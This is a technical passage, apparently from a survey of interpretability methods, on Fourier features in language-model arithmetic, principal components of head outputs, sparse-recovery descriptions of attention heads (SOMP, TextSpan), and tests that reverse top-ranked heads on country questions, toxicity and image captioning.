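$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}f(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N},$$

which measures how well the list matches a wave that repeats every $N/k$ numbers. Take a component that gives even numbers a logit of 1 and odd numbers a logit of 0. Four numbers are enough to show the result:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum of products with the logits |
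|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Wave of period 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave of period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The wave of period 2 rises and falls with the logits, so its products with them add up. The products for the wave of period 4 cancel, even if the wave starts one number later. The logits equal $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(\pi n)$, a constant plus a single wave of period 2, so the spectrum has one peak. A component that favours odd numbers gives a sum of −2 and a peak of the same height. The height therefore shows that the component separates even from odd numbers, but not which it favours.

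On the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", MLP layer 33 favoured even numbers, consistent with the answer, 108, and its largest peak was at period 2. Attention layer 40 had its largest peaks at periods 5 and 10. Over the whole test set, the last 15 layers had peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A pattern that repeats every five numbers but isn't a pure sine wave also contains a wave at half that period, so the peak at 2.5 doesn't require any arithmetic with the number 2.5.

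Zhou and colleagues argue that slow waves give the rough size of the answer and fast waves, with periods of about 10 or less, pick out the exact number. To test this, they replaced each component output $x$ by the closest vector $y$ whose number logits contain none of a chosen set of waves:

$$\min_y \|x-y\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F_\Gamma W_U\,y=0,$$

where the rows of $F_\Gamma$ are the waves to remove and $W_U$ is restricted to number tokens. Accuracy changed as follows:

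| Removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. Removing the fast waves takes out roughly four times as many directions as removing the slow ones but hardly affected the MLP layers, so the number of directions removed cannot explain the damage.

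Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate size and attention layers mainly do the modular arithmetic, such as deciding whether the answer is even. The table supports a less strict division. Removing fast waves from only the MLP layers lowers the score by under 2 points, but removing them from the MLP layers after removing them from the attention layers lowers it by another 51. The MLP layers can evidently supply much of the same information when the attention layers do not.

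The peaks come from pre-training on text. The same network trained on addition from random weights had no peaks and reached 94.4 per cent accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 model reached 54 per cent when trained on addition from random weights, but 100 per cent when it started with number embeddings from a pre-trained model.

### Where the addition happens

Later work confirmed the periods but not the division of labour. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers below 100. They describe the vector for a number $a$ as a helix that combines $a$ with sines and cosines of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, patching in this nine-term description raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for its first nine principal components.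 For multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so it leaves out part of what the model stores about numbers.

In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mostly carry the two numbers to the last position, where MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them and later MLP layers write the answer. Five other heads, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, read the finished sum from the residual stream and write it to the logits. These five could produce strong Fourier peaks without doing any addition. Similar heads may explain part of the earlier result on attention layers, though the two studies used different models. A Fourier peak in a head's logits shows that the head writes a periodic pattern, but one has to trace the head's inputs to find where the model computed it.

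Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLP layers combine the two numbers. They suspect that the layers use identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$.

A circular arrangement can also suggest the wrong calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle on which it represents the months. When they copied the relevant part of the layer-18 vector from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such transfers worked in at least 40 per cent of cases for months, weekdays and hours.

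Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition prompt, produced the sum before reduction modulo 12 over 60 per cent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high. At this stage the model still represented 9 and 21 differently, although both lead to September. The same 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 do the addition for all these tasks, using periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12 or 7. The circle of months appears at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

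### Peaks without usable structure

Even a real peak may not mean a model has learned anything about arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every type of model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same data and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit from the embeddings. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored near 0, although its peak at period 10 was larger.

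They also proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work. A simplified version of their construction gives each number $n=2m+r$ the one-entry embedding $e(n)=r+Bm$, where $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers. If $B=0$, all even numbers map to 0 and all odd numbers to 1, so one threshold separates them. If $B=10$, the embeddings of 0 to 5 are 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and no single threshold separates even from odd. But each odd number's embedding is still 1 higher than that of the even number before it, so the peak at period 2 is the same for both values of $B$.

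The raw counts raise a more direct problem for component logits, because a component that always favours common numbers, whatever the question, could show the same peaks. To rule this out, researchers have to check that the waves shift with the correct answer. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-2 wave in the component outputs of their GPT-2 model, it still got 99.6 per cent of answers right as to odd or even, so the model passes such a check at that period.

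Random logits also produce an uneven spectrum, so small peaks need a further test. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) counts a frequency only if its power is more than twice that of a null baseline. This threshold guards against noise, but not against a regular pattern that comes from word counts.

### Principal components of head outputs

Singular values and number waves use components fixed in advance by the output matrix or the order of the numbers. Principal component analysis takes its components from the data. Let $a_1,\dots,a_N$ be one head's outputs on $N$ inputs, with mean $\mu$. The principal components are the eigenvectors $\phi_i$ of the covariance matrix

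$$C=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_n-\mu)(a_n-\mu)^\top ,$$

and each eigenvalue, divided by the sum of all eigenvalues, is the share of the head's variance along that direction.

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) applied this to transformers that process images, including several versions of CLIP, which matches images with text. These models also add up the outputs of their heads and MLP layers. Across 80,000 photographs, the first component accounted for about 50 per cent of a head's variance in early layers and about 10 per cent in late ones. The number of components needed to reach 99 per cent kept growing with depth.

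Another estimate of dimension, which allows for curved surfaces, peaked in the middle layers and then fell. Late heads may therefore vary in only a few ways, but along curves that take many straight directions to describe. If so, principal components summarize these heads less compactly, even though they contribute most directly to the output.

In some late heads, the first component alone captures the head's apparent speciality. Basile and colleagues used the kind of sparse approximation covered in the next section to match text descriptions to whole heads and, separately, to their first components. The two sets of descriptions were nearly the same for some heads but differed substantially for others, which suggests that the roles of the latter are spread across several components.

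To see whether components stay the same on other kinds of images, the researchers compared each head's components on ImageNet, a broad photograph collection, with those on 13 other sets. They matched components greedily by cosine and weighted each match by how much the outputs vary along the two directions. With $c_n$ as the cosine of the $n$-th matched pair and $w_n, w'_n$ as the weights, the similarity is essentially

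$$\mathrm{sim}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_n (c_n w_n w'_n)^2}{\sum_n (w_n w'_n)^2}} .$$

Early heads had almost identical components on every set, and similarity declined with depth. Near the output, only a few heads stood out on each set. One that specialises in numbers stood out on both handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. Another stood out on both of these sets and on random pixels, so high similarity alone doesn't show that a head is specialised.

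The ResiDual method then gives each component its own weight. If the rows of $\Phi$ are a head's principal components, the new output is

$$a'=\Phi^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(a-\mu),$$

where training on labelled images sets the weights $\lambda$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the average accuracy of OpenCLIP-L, an open version of CLIP, on ten image classification tasks.

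| Change to the model | Trained numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% |
| Weights on the components of the final output | 768 | 84% |
| Full linear map applied to the final output | 590,000 | 91% |
| Weights on the components of all heads and MLP layers | 43,000 | 92% |
| The same for heads only, using the components that cover 90% of the variance | 13,200 | 91% |

Using one weight per head, without splitting the heads into components, gave 84 per cent, so much of the improvement comes from changing the balance within heads. On house numbers, ResiDual raised accuracy from 41 to 86 per cent, while the linear map reached 75. Weighting the outputs before adding them can preserve information that the sum would lose. If two heads write opposite vectors, they cancel, and no map applied afterwards can recover either one.

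These gains show that the components contain useful information, but not that the original model used it, because the weights came from training on each task. The method also works only if some component already contains the information needed for the task. Basile and colleagues tested it on image models, so the figures may not carry over to heads in language models.

Variance is also an unreliable measure of importance. A principal component with a small share of the variance can still determine which of two tokens gets the higher logit if it lies along the difference between their directions. Subtracting the mean removes anything a part of the model writes identically on every input. The vector behind LLaMA 2's attention sink is the same for every text, so a principal component analysis of the first-position output of the MLP layer that writes it would find no variation, even though removing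 the vector badly damages the model.

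## Describing a head by sparse recovery over the vocabulary

A principal component shows how a head's outputs vary, but it doesn't identify a word that describes them. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) instead reconstruct a head's outputs over a dataset from a few rows of the unembedding matrix, and describe the head by the tokens those rows correspond to. The same calculation measures how much of a head's output a given list of words can account for, and heads can be ranked by this score.

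The method comes from sparse recovery, a branch of signal processing that approximates a vector with as few members of a fixed dictionary as possible.

### Choosing a few atoms

Let the atoms $d_1,\dots,d_V$ be the token directions and $h$ a head output. The task is to find coefficients $w_j$ that rebuild $h$ well, with only a few of them different from zero. sparse-representation's *Source code for sparse.greedy_pursuit*, the documentation of a Python library, gives the standard form:

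$$\min_w \Big\|h-\sum_j w_j d_j\Big\|^2\quad\text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero } w_j .$$

The limit $k$ is essential because Mistral-7B has 32,000 token directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so without a limit there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same vector. Trying every set of five token directions would take nearly $3\times10^{20}$ fits, so practical algorithms add one direction at a time.

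Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published the simplest of these, matching pursuit, in 1993. It keeps a remainder $r$, which starts as $h$. (The usual name for $r$ is the residual, but it has nothing to do with the residual stream.) If all atoms have length 1, each step picks the atom $d_p$ with the largest $|d_j\cdot r|$ and subtracts its share:

$$r\leftarrow r-(d_p\cdot r)\,d_p .$$

This lowers the squared length of the remainder by $(d_p\cdot r)^2$, so each step takes the atom that reduces the error most. But when atoms overlap, subtracting one can bring back some error along an earlier one. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by recomputing all the coefficients after every pick.

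Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, or SOMP, extends the method to many vectors. It looks for one small set of atoms that suits all of a head's outputs, while each output keeps its own coefficients. With the outputs $h_1,\dots,h_n$ as the rows of a matrix $H$, and the remainders $r_1,\dots,r_n$ as the rows of $R$, SOMP starts from $R=H$ and an empty set $S$. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick the atom with the largest total overlap, $p=\arg\max_j\sum_i|d_j\cdot r_i|$, and add it to $S$.
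2. Refit all coefficients by least squares, $W=\arg\min_W\|H-W D_S\|_F^2$, where the rows of $D_S$ are the chosen atoms and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries.
3. Update the remainders, $R=H-W D_S$.

Each round adds one atom, and Basile and colleagues typically run 50 rounds when they score heads. Their printed pseudocode leaves the newest atom out of the refit, which contradicts their equations. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), gives the corrected version.

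### Two outputs and three tokens

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens, and a head writes $(3,1)$ on prompt A and $(3,-1)$ on prompt B. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits are:

| Token | Direction | Prompt A | Prompt B | Mean | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "American" | $(1,0)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| "Americans" | $(0.96,0.28)$ | 3.16 | 2.60 | 2.88 | 5.76 |
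| "July" | $(0,1)$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

A list ordered by mean logit begins with two forms of the same word. "July" has a mean logit of zero because the head raises its logit on one prompt and lowers it by the same amount on the other.

SOMP first picks "American", which has the largest sum of absolute values. Its best coefficient is 3 on both prompts, which leaves remainders of $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The total squared length, or energy, drops from 20 to 2, so this atom accounts for 90 per cent of it. On the remainders, the sums of absolute values are 0 for "American", 0.56 for "Americans" and 2 for "July", so SOMP picks "July" next. The two atoms together rebuild both outputs exactly.

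"American" and "Americans" would also have rebuilt them exactly, since any two non-parallel directions span a plane. But we would learn little about the head from the coefficients, which would be −0.43 and 3.57 on prompt A and 6.43 and −3.57 on prompt B. SOMP avoids this pair because "Americans" points mostly in the same direction as "American", so it overlaps little with the remainders once "American" has been chosen.

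Prompt A alone gives a different description. Matching pursuit first picks "Americans" with a coefficient of 3.16, then "July" with a coefficient of 0.115, leaving a remainder of $(-0.034,0)$. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the same two tokens but refits the coefficients to 3.125 and 0.125, which leaves no remainder.

### How close the logit lens is to matching pursuit

Basile and colleagues write that applying the logit lens to one vector is equivalent to a single step of matching pursuit. Both methods start by taking the inner product of the vector with each token direction, but they are guaranteed to give the same top token only if three further conditions hold.

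The atoms must include the model's final normalisation. Its learned gains $G$ can change the order of the tokens, so the atom for token $v$ should be $G u_v$ rather than $u_v$. *Head Pursuit* takes its atoms directly from the unembedding matrix. In models with LayerNorm, the lens also adds a fixed term to each token's logit, and matching pursuit has no equivalent term.

The atoms must also have equal length. Suppose one token direction has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with the head output, and another has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. The lens ranks the longer one higher (0.6 against 0.5), although it would account for only 9 per cent of the output's energy and the shorter one for 25 per cent. Standard matching pursuit would pick the shorter one because it uses atoms of length 1. The pseudocode in *Head Pursuit* doesn't rescale the atoms, so its selection rule favours longer atoms, as the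 lens does. The refit isn't affected, because changing an atom's length only rescales its coefficient.

Finally, the inner product with the largest absolute value must be positive. If a head's output has inner products of 3 with "American" and −5 with "July", the lens ranks "American" at the top and "July" at the bottom, while matching pursuit picks "July".

Even when all three conditions hold, the agreement covers only one token. The lens takes its whole list from a single set of inner products, so near-duplicates appear together, whereas matching pursuit computes new inner products after every pick. Over a dataset, the first step of SOMP ranks tokens by their average absolute logit, so positive and negative logits for a token like "July" in the example both raise its rank instead of canceling as they would in the mean.

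### Four heads in Mistral-7B

Basile and colleagues ran SOMP on the heads of Mistral-7B with questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz dataset. They averaged each head's output over all tokens of a prompt, so each prompt contributed one row to $H$. For comparison, they applied the logit lens to the same heads, took the five highest-scoring tokens for each prompt, and listed the five that occurred most often across prompts.

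| Head (counting from 0) | Their label | SOMP | Pooled logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
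| Layer 30, head 28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The SOMP lists are easier to label. The repeated entries in the lens lists are presumably separate tokens that look the same in print, for instance with and without a leading space. Once "American" is in the set, SOMP is unlikely to add "Americans" or "America".

This also means a varied SOMP list is weak evidence that the head is varied. Four of the five lens words for the head in layer 18 concern the pandemic, which may have been its main topic on these questions. SOMP covers that topic with "COVID" and then selects politicians' names, and the list alone doesn't show how much each later name adds. The label "politics" could therefore describe only a small part of the head's output. "Sunday" and "breakfast" suggest that the output of the head in layer 25 also relates to times more broadly than its label implies.

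The pooling rule for the lens is also fairly crude, since it ignores logit size. Ranking tokens by average absolute logit would be a closer comparison, because it would show how much of the improvement comes from removing duplicates and how much from using logit size.

Averaging over prompt tokens also makes the results harder to interpret, because every prompt contains the same instruction to answer "in 1–3 words only", so part of each averaged output is the same for all questions. Some of what the number head writes could be a response to that instruction. Because SOMP allows negative coefficients, the lists also don't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the listed words.

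### Sentences as atoms: TextSpan

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) had earlier introduced TextSpan, a closely related algorithm for image models. CLIP's image and text encoders are trained to place an image and its caption close together in a shared space, so the vector for any sentence can serve as an atom. Gandelsman et al. used 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT and applied the algorithm to the 64 heads in the last four layers of a large CLIP model, since the earlier attention layers and all the MLP layers contribute little directly to the model's output.

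For some heads, the top descriptions concern one property, such as shape or number. One head got "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and another got descriptions of images with six subjects, four people or the number 3.

In each round, TextSpan picks the description whose inner products with the head's outputs vary most across images. It then removes that description's direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions. This removal has the same effect as SOMP's refit, because both leave the part of each output that is perpendicular to every atom chosen so far. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment* shows that the two algorithms differ only in how they pick the next atom and prepare the dictionary.

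The selection rule can change the description completely. In the example with three tokens, "American" has a logit of 3 on both prompts, so its variance is zero. TextSpan would pick "July" first, with a variance of 1, leaving no variance to explain. SOMP describes what the head writes most, while TextSpan describes what changes across inputs. The changing part matters more for classifying images, because a vector that a head adds to every image can't help tell them apart. In a language model, though, a head that always promotes "American" still affects what the model writes.

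To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 chosen descriptions, and replaced the direct contributions of all other components with averages. The model's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25 to 72.77 per cent. However, each head in this model has an internal width of 64, so its outputs occupy about 64 dimensions. TextSpan first projects every description onto that space, so almost any 60 directions would cover most of it. The tests with fewer directions are more informative, and the ChatGPT descriptions also gave higher accuracy in those tests than common English words or random vectors.

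Many heads have no obvious role. The top five descriptions for one head in layer 20 include a photo taken in Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and "A breeze". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent function, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may make sense only together. All three explanations could also apply to language models, where a dictionary of single tokens is in some ways more restrictive than a dictionary of sentences.

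Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, ran TextSpan on six CLIP models, had ChatGPT propose one property for each head, and checked by hand whether at least three of the head's descriptions matched it. They conclude that larger models are easier to interpret. This is clear for the OpenCLIP models, where 56.2 per cent of heads passed in the large model and 14.5 and 16.6 per cent in the two smaller ones. The gap was much narrower among OpenAI's models, with 45.3 per cent for the large one and 43.7 and 35.4 per cent for the others.

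### J-lens vectors as atoms

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, decompose the residual stream at a single position instead of one head's outputs over a dataset. They use the J-lens vectors for that layer as atoms and require non-negative coefficients, so a word's vector can be added but not subtracted. In the three-token example, a non-negative fit to $(3,-1)$ could use "American" but not "July", so it would capture only 90 per cent of the energy.

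They compute the fit with gradient pursuit, a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit that needs less computation because it adjusts the coefficients along the gradient instead of solving the least-squares problem exactly. As with SOMP, the resulting list of tokens has fewer near-duplicates than a list of the tokens with the highest lens scores.

| | Head Pursuit | TextSpan | J-lens decomposition |
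|---|---|---|---|
| What it rebuilds | One head's outputs over many prompts | One head's outputs over many images | One residual stream vector |
| Atoms | Token directions | Vectors for sentences | J-lens vectors |
| Negative coefficients | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Effect of a constant output | Counts towards the choice of atoms | Has no influence on it | Not applicable to a single vector |

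To decide how many atoms to keep, Gurnee and colleagues compared the improvement from each additional J-lens vector with that from an additional random direction. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors stopped helping more than random directions after about 25 atoms at a typical position. In the first third of the layers, this happened after very few. The 25 vectors needn't stand for 25 separate ideas, since the J-lens list contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the model had read only the word "shark".

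With that many atoms, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the residual stream's variance than the same number of random directions did.

### What a small share implies

As with principal components, a component with a small share of a head output's energy can still have a large effect on a logit. Suppose a head output has length 10 and its component along a unit-length token direction is 2. That component holds 4 per cent of the output's energy. Ignoring normalisation, it adds 2 to the token's logit, and the rest of the output adds nothing because it is perpendicular to the token direction.

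The architecture also leads one to expect small shares. A head in Mistral-7B has an internal width of 128, so it can write to at most 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. If training had not aligned those dimensions with a given token, they would contain only about 128/4,096, or 3.1 per cent, of the token direction's squared length, and no output of that head could have more than about 3 per cent of its energy along that token. A higher share shows that the head's output matrix is unusually well aligned with the token.

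Gurnee and colleagues tested directly whether the small part matters. They took vectors that represent concepts, such as particular sports, and split each into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and the rest. The J-lens part held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped the chosen item for another inside the model. Swaps along the J-lens part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swaps along the rest. When they also held the J-lens coordinates at their original values, the effect of swaps along the rest fell to zero.

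However, the test scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. The J-lens part, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so the test enlarged it roughly fourfold. The result shows that the J-lens part has far more effect per unit of length on what the model names, but not how the two parts compare at their actual sizes. The J-lens part should also have some advantage because of how the J-lens is built.

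The model also uses the remaining 90 per cent or more. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. The model evidently did those tasks with information outside the removed directions. A small share means that the list of words is an incomplete description of the vector, even if it contains exactly the words that matter for the answer.

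### The explained-variance score

To rank heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues keep only the token directions for a list of related words, run SOMP with this restricted dictionary, and calculate how much of each head's output it rebuilds. If $P_S$ is the projection onto the span of the chosen atoms, the score is

$$E=1-\frac{\|H-WD_S\|_F^2}{\|H\|_F^2}=\frac{\sum_i\|P_S h_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|h_i\|^2}.$$

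If the list has 50 words or fewer, 50 rounds are enough for SOMP to use all of them. The order in which it picks them then doesn't affect the score, which is the share of the head's energy within the span of the whole list. For the ten digits, for example, the greedy search gives the same score as an ordinary projection.

The words should also be single tokens. For Gemma3-12B, Basile and colleagues had to drop multi-token words from a sentiment list to prevent SOMP from selecting heads that specialise in individual letters.

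**Chance level.** A random set of $k$ directions also explains something. The projection $P$ onto their span has a trace of $k$, and because no direction in the space is favoured, its average must be a multiple of the identity. The trace of the identity is $d$, so $\mathbb{E}[P]=\tfrac{k}{d}I$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[E]=\frac{k}{d}.$$

Fifty random atoms in 4,096 dimensions would explain 1.2 per cent, and ten would explain 0.24 per cent, so scores for word lists of different lengths can't be compared without a correction. Scores from SOMP and TextSpan can't be compared either, because projecting the atoms onto a head's own space first makes each of them explain far more. In a 128-dimensional space, 50 random directions would explain 39 per cent.

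The figure of 1.2 per cent assumes that the choice of atoms doesn't depend on the head. When the list is longer than 50 words, SOMP picks the ones that fit best, which raises the chance level. Suppose the list consists of 1,000 random directions and the head writes the same vector on every input. A random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of that vector's energy on average, but the best 5 per cent average about 5.6 times as much, so the best 50 together account for 6 to 7 per cent. If the head's outputs instead spread evenly over 128 dimensions, the directions differ much less in how much energy they account for, and the best 50 explain only about 1.5 per cent. With long lists, a head with repetitive outputs gets a higher score by chance than one with varied outputs.

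Real token directions aren't random either. If they share a large common component, as GPT-Neo's embeddings do, a head that writes along that component will score well for almost any list. Scoring the same head on an equally long list of unrelated words would give a better baseline than $k/d$.

A share of variance is normally computed after subtracting the mean from the outputs. Basile and colleagues call their score a fraction of variance, but the pseudocode in their appendix starts from the raw outputs $H$ and never subtracts a mean. Maiorca gives the algorithm in the same form. As written, the score is a share of energy and includes whatever the head writes on every input. Centring the outputs can reverse a ranking. In the example with three tokens, a list containing only "American" scores 90 per cent on the raw outputs and zero after centring, while a list containing only "July" goes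 from 10 to 100 per cent.

The score depends only on squared lengths, so replacing every output $h_i$ with $-h_i$ does not change it. A head that lowers the logit of every colour word therefore gets the same score as one that raises them by the same amount. The coefficients in $W$ can help tell the two apart, but they are hard to interpret when the atoms overlap, as "American" and "Americans" did above. The average logit the head adds to the listed words is a simpler check.

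Multiplying all of a head's outputs by the same number doesn't affect the score. A head whose outputs are a hundred times smaller than another's can therefore rank higher if they lie closer to the span of the listed words, even though the head may hardly affect any prediction.

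## Ranking attention heads and testing the ranking

Ranking heads requires one number per head. There are three natural ways to compute it from lens readings, and they can rank the same heads differently. In the formulas below, which omit normalisation, $h_i$ is a head's output on prompt $i$ of $n$, the word list has $k$ words with token directions $u_v$, and $y_i$ is the correct answer to prompt $i$.

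| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | $\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i\sum_v u_v\cdot h_i$ | How much the head raises the listed words on average |
| Explained variance | $\sum_i\lVert P_S h_i\rVert^2 \big/ \sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2$ | What share of the head's output the listed words can rebuild |
| Answer contribution | $\frac1n\sum_i u_{y_i}\cdot h_i$ | How much the head raises each prompt's own answer |

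Suppose the list contains only "France", with direction $(1,0,0)$, and "Japan", with direction $(0,1,0)$. One prompt calls for "France" and another for "Japan". Four heads then get these scores:

| Head | Output for "France" prompt | Output for "Japan" prompt | Mean logit | Explained variance | Answer contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(2,0,0)$ | $(0,2,0)$ | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| B | $(2,2,6)$ | $(2,2,6)$ | 2 | 18% | 2 |
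| C | $(0.1,-0.1,0)$ | $(-0.1,0.1,0)$ | 0 | 100% | 0.1 |
| D | $(-2,0,0)$ | $(0,-2,0)$ | −1 | 100% | −2 |

The mean logit ranks B first, although B raises both countries' logits equally and so can't help the model choose between them. Explained variance gives A, C and D the same score, although C's output is tiny and D pushes against the right answer. The answer contribution separates A, C and D but gives A and B the same score. The logit difference between the right and wrong countries is 2 for A and 0 for B, so it would separate them.

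The mean logit also loses a lot of information. All its steps are linear, so it equals $\bar u\cdot\bar h$, the inner product of the average token direction and the average head output. It therefore misses effects that cancel out across prompts. Like explained variance, it can also give a head a high score for writing along a direction that the listed words share with many other words.

### Reversing heads on country questions

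To test the explained-variance ranking, Basile and colleagues replaced each top head's output $h$ with $-h$. The later layers received the reversed output, so the test also covers indirect effects. They ranked the heads of Mistral-7B using a list of country names and the heads' outputs on TriviaQA training questions, then measured performance on separate questions. Country names make up just over 6 per cent of the test answers.

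Reversing eight heads, or 0.8 per cent of the total, clearly lowered the model's score on country questions. The score on other questions fell more gradually as the researchers reversed more heads. The heads with the highest mean logit for country names also mattered, but reversing them hurt country questions and other questions about equally. For comparison, the researchers reversed ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the explained-variance set and none in common with it. Reversing these sets had little effect.

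Some damage to other questions is unsurprising, since a question about a war or a president can involve a country even if its answer isn't one. However, the random sets match the layers of the explained-variance heads, so there is no such control for the mean-logit heads. If the mean-logit heads lie in layers that are more sensitive in general, part of the broad damage may be due to the layers rather than the choice of heads.

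### Toxic text

Toxicity is a harder case because the ranking depends on a word list, and nobody has a complete list of the words that make a text toxic. Basile and colleagues gave Mistral-7B prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and TET, two collections that tend to provoke offensive replies. They used Llama 3.1 to pick out the offensive words in the replies, then ranked the heads with those words. After reversing the top heads, they counted the replies that a trained classifier labelled toxic. The table gives the count relative to the unmodified model.

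| Prompts | Heads reversed | Explained variance | Mean logit | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The mean logit did slightly better with eight heads on TET, and explained variance did better in the other five rows, by 0.05 to 0.19. Only the random heads have a measure of spread, so gaps of 0.02 or 0.05 could be noise.

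The researchers also counted toxic words that they had kept out of the ranking. Reversing 32 heads cut these words to 0.72 of their usual frequency on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.56 on TET, which suggests that the ranking reflects more than the listed words. Reversing eight heads did not change their frequency on RealToxicityPrompts, but the classifier flagged 17 per cent fewer replies. The researchers did not measure fluency, and an incoherent reply may also count as less toxic.

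### Naming images and writing captions

LLaVA-NeXT-7B combines Mistral-7B with a network that turns images into vectors. Basile and colleagues showed it images from six collections and asked it to name the class of each. They ranked heads by their average output over the image patches, with the class names as the word list. Accuracy after reversing 16 heads, relative to the unmodified model, was:

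| Images | Explained variance | Mean logit | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

With 32 heads, the texture score fell to 0.58. On handwritten digits, the mean-logit heads had almost caught up by then, at 0.14 against 0.12.

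Collections with related content shared many of their top heads. The overlap was large between the two digit collections and between the satellite and aerial images, and reversing the heads chosen for one collection in a pair reduced accuracy on the other. Reversing the heads chosen for digits also reduced accuracy on traffic signs, many of which show numbers. Basile and colleagues conclude that some heads help recognise numbers in quite different kinds of images.

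The design makes some of this overlap likely. Both digit collections have the same ten class names, so the ranking uses the same word list for both. The model also has to write the class name, so reversing a head that writes digits could stop it from naming a digit it has recognised correctly. A yes-or-no question, such as whether two pictures show the same digit, would help separate recognising from naming.

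For photograph captions, the researchers ranked heads using lists of words for colours, sentiments and quantities. They multiplied the top heads' outputs by −1 to suppress a topic, or by 5 to promote it. They counted the listed words in the captions and measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with human-written ones. All figures are for 16 changed heads and are relative to the unmodified model.

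| Topic | Suppressing: words | Suppressing: quality | Promoting: words | Promoting: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| Quantities | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.93 |

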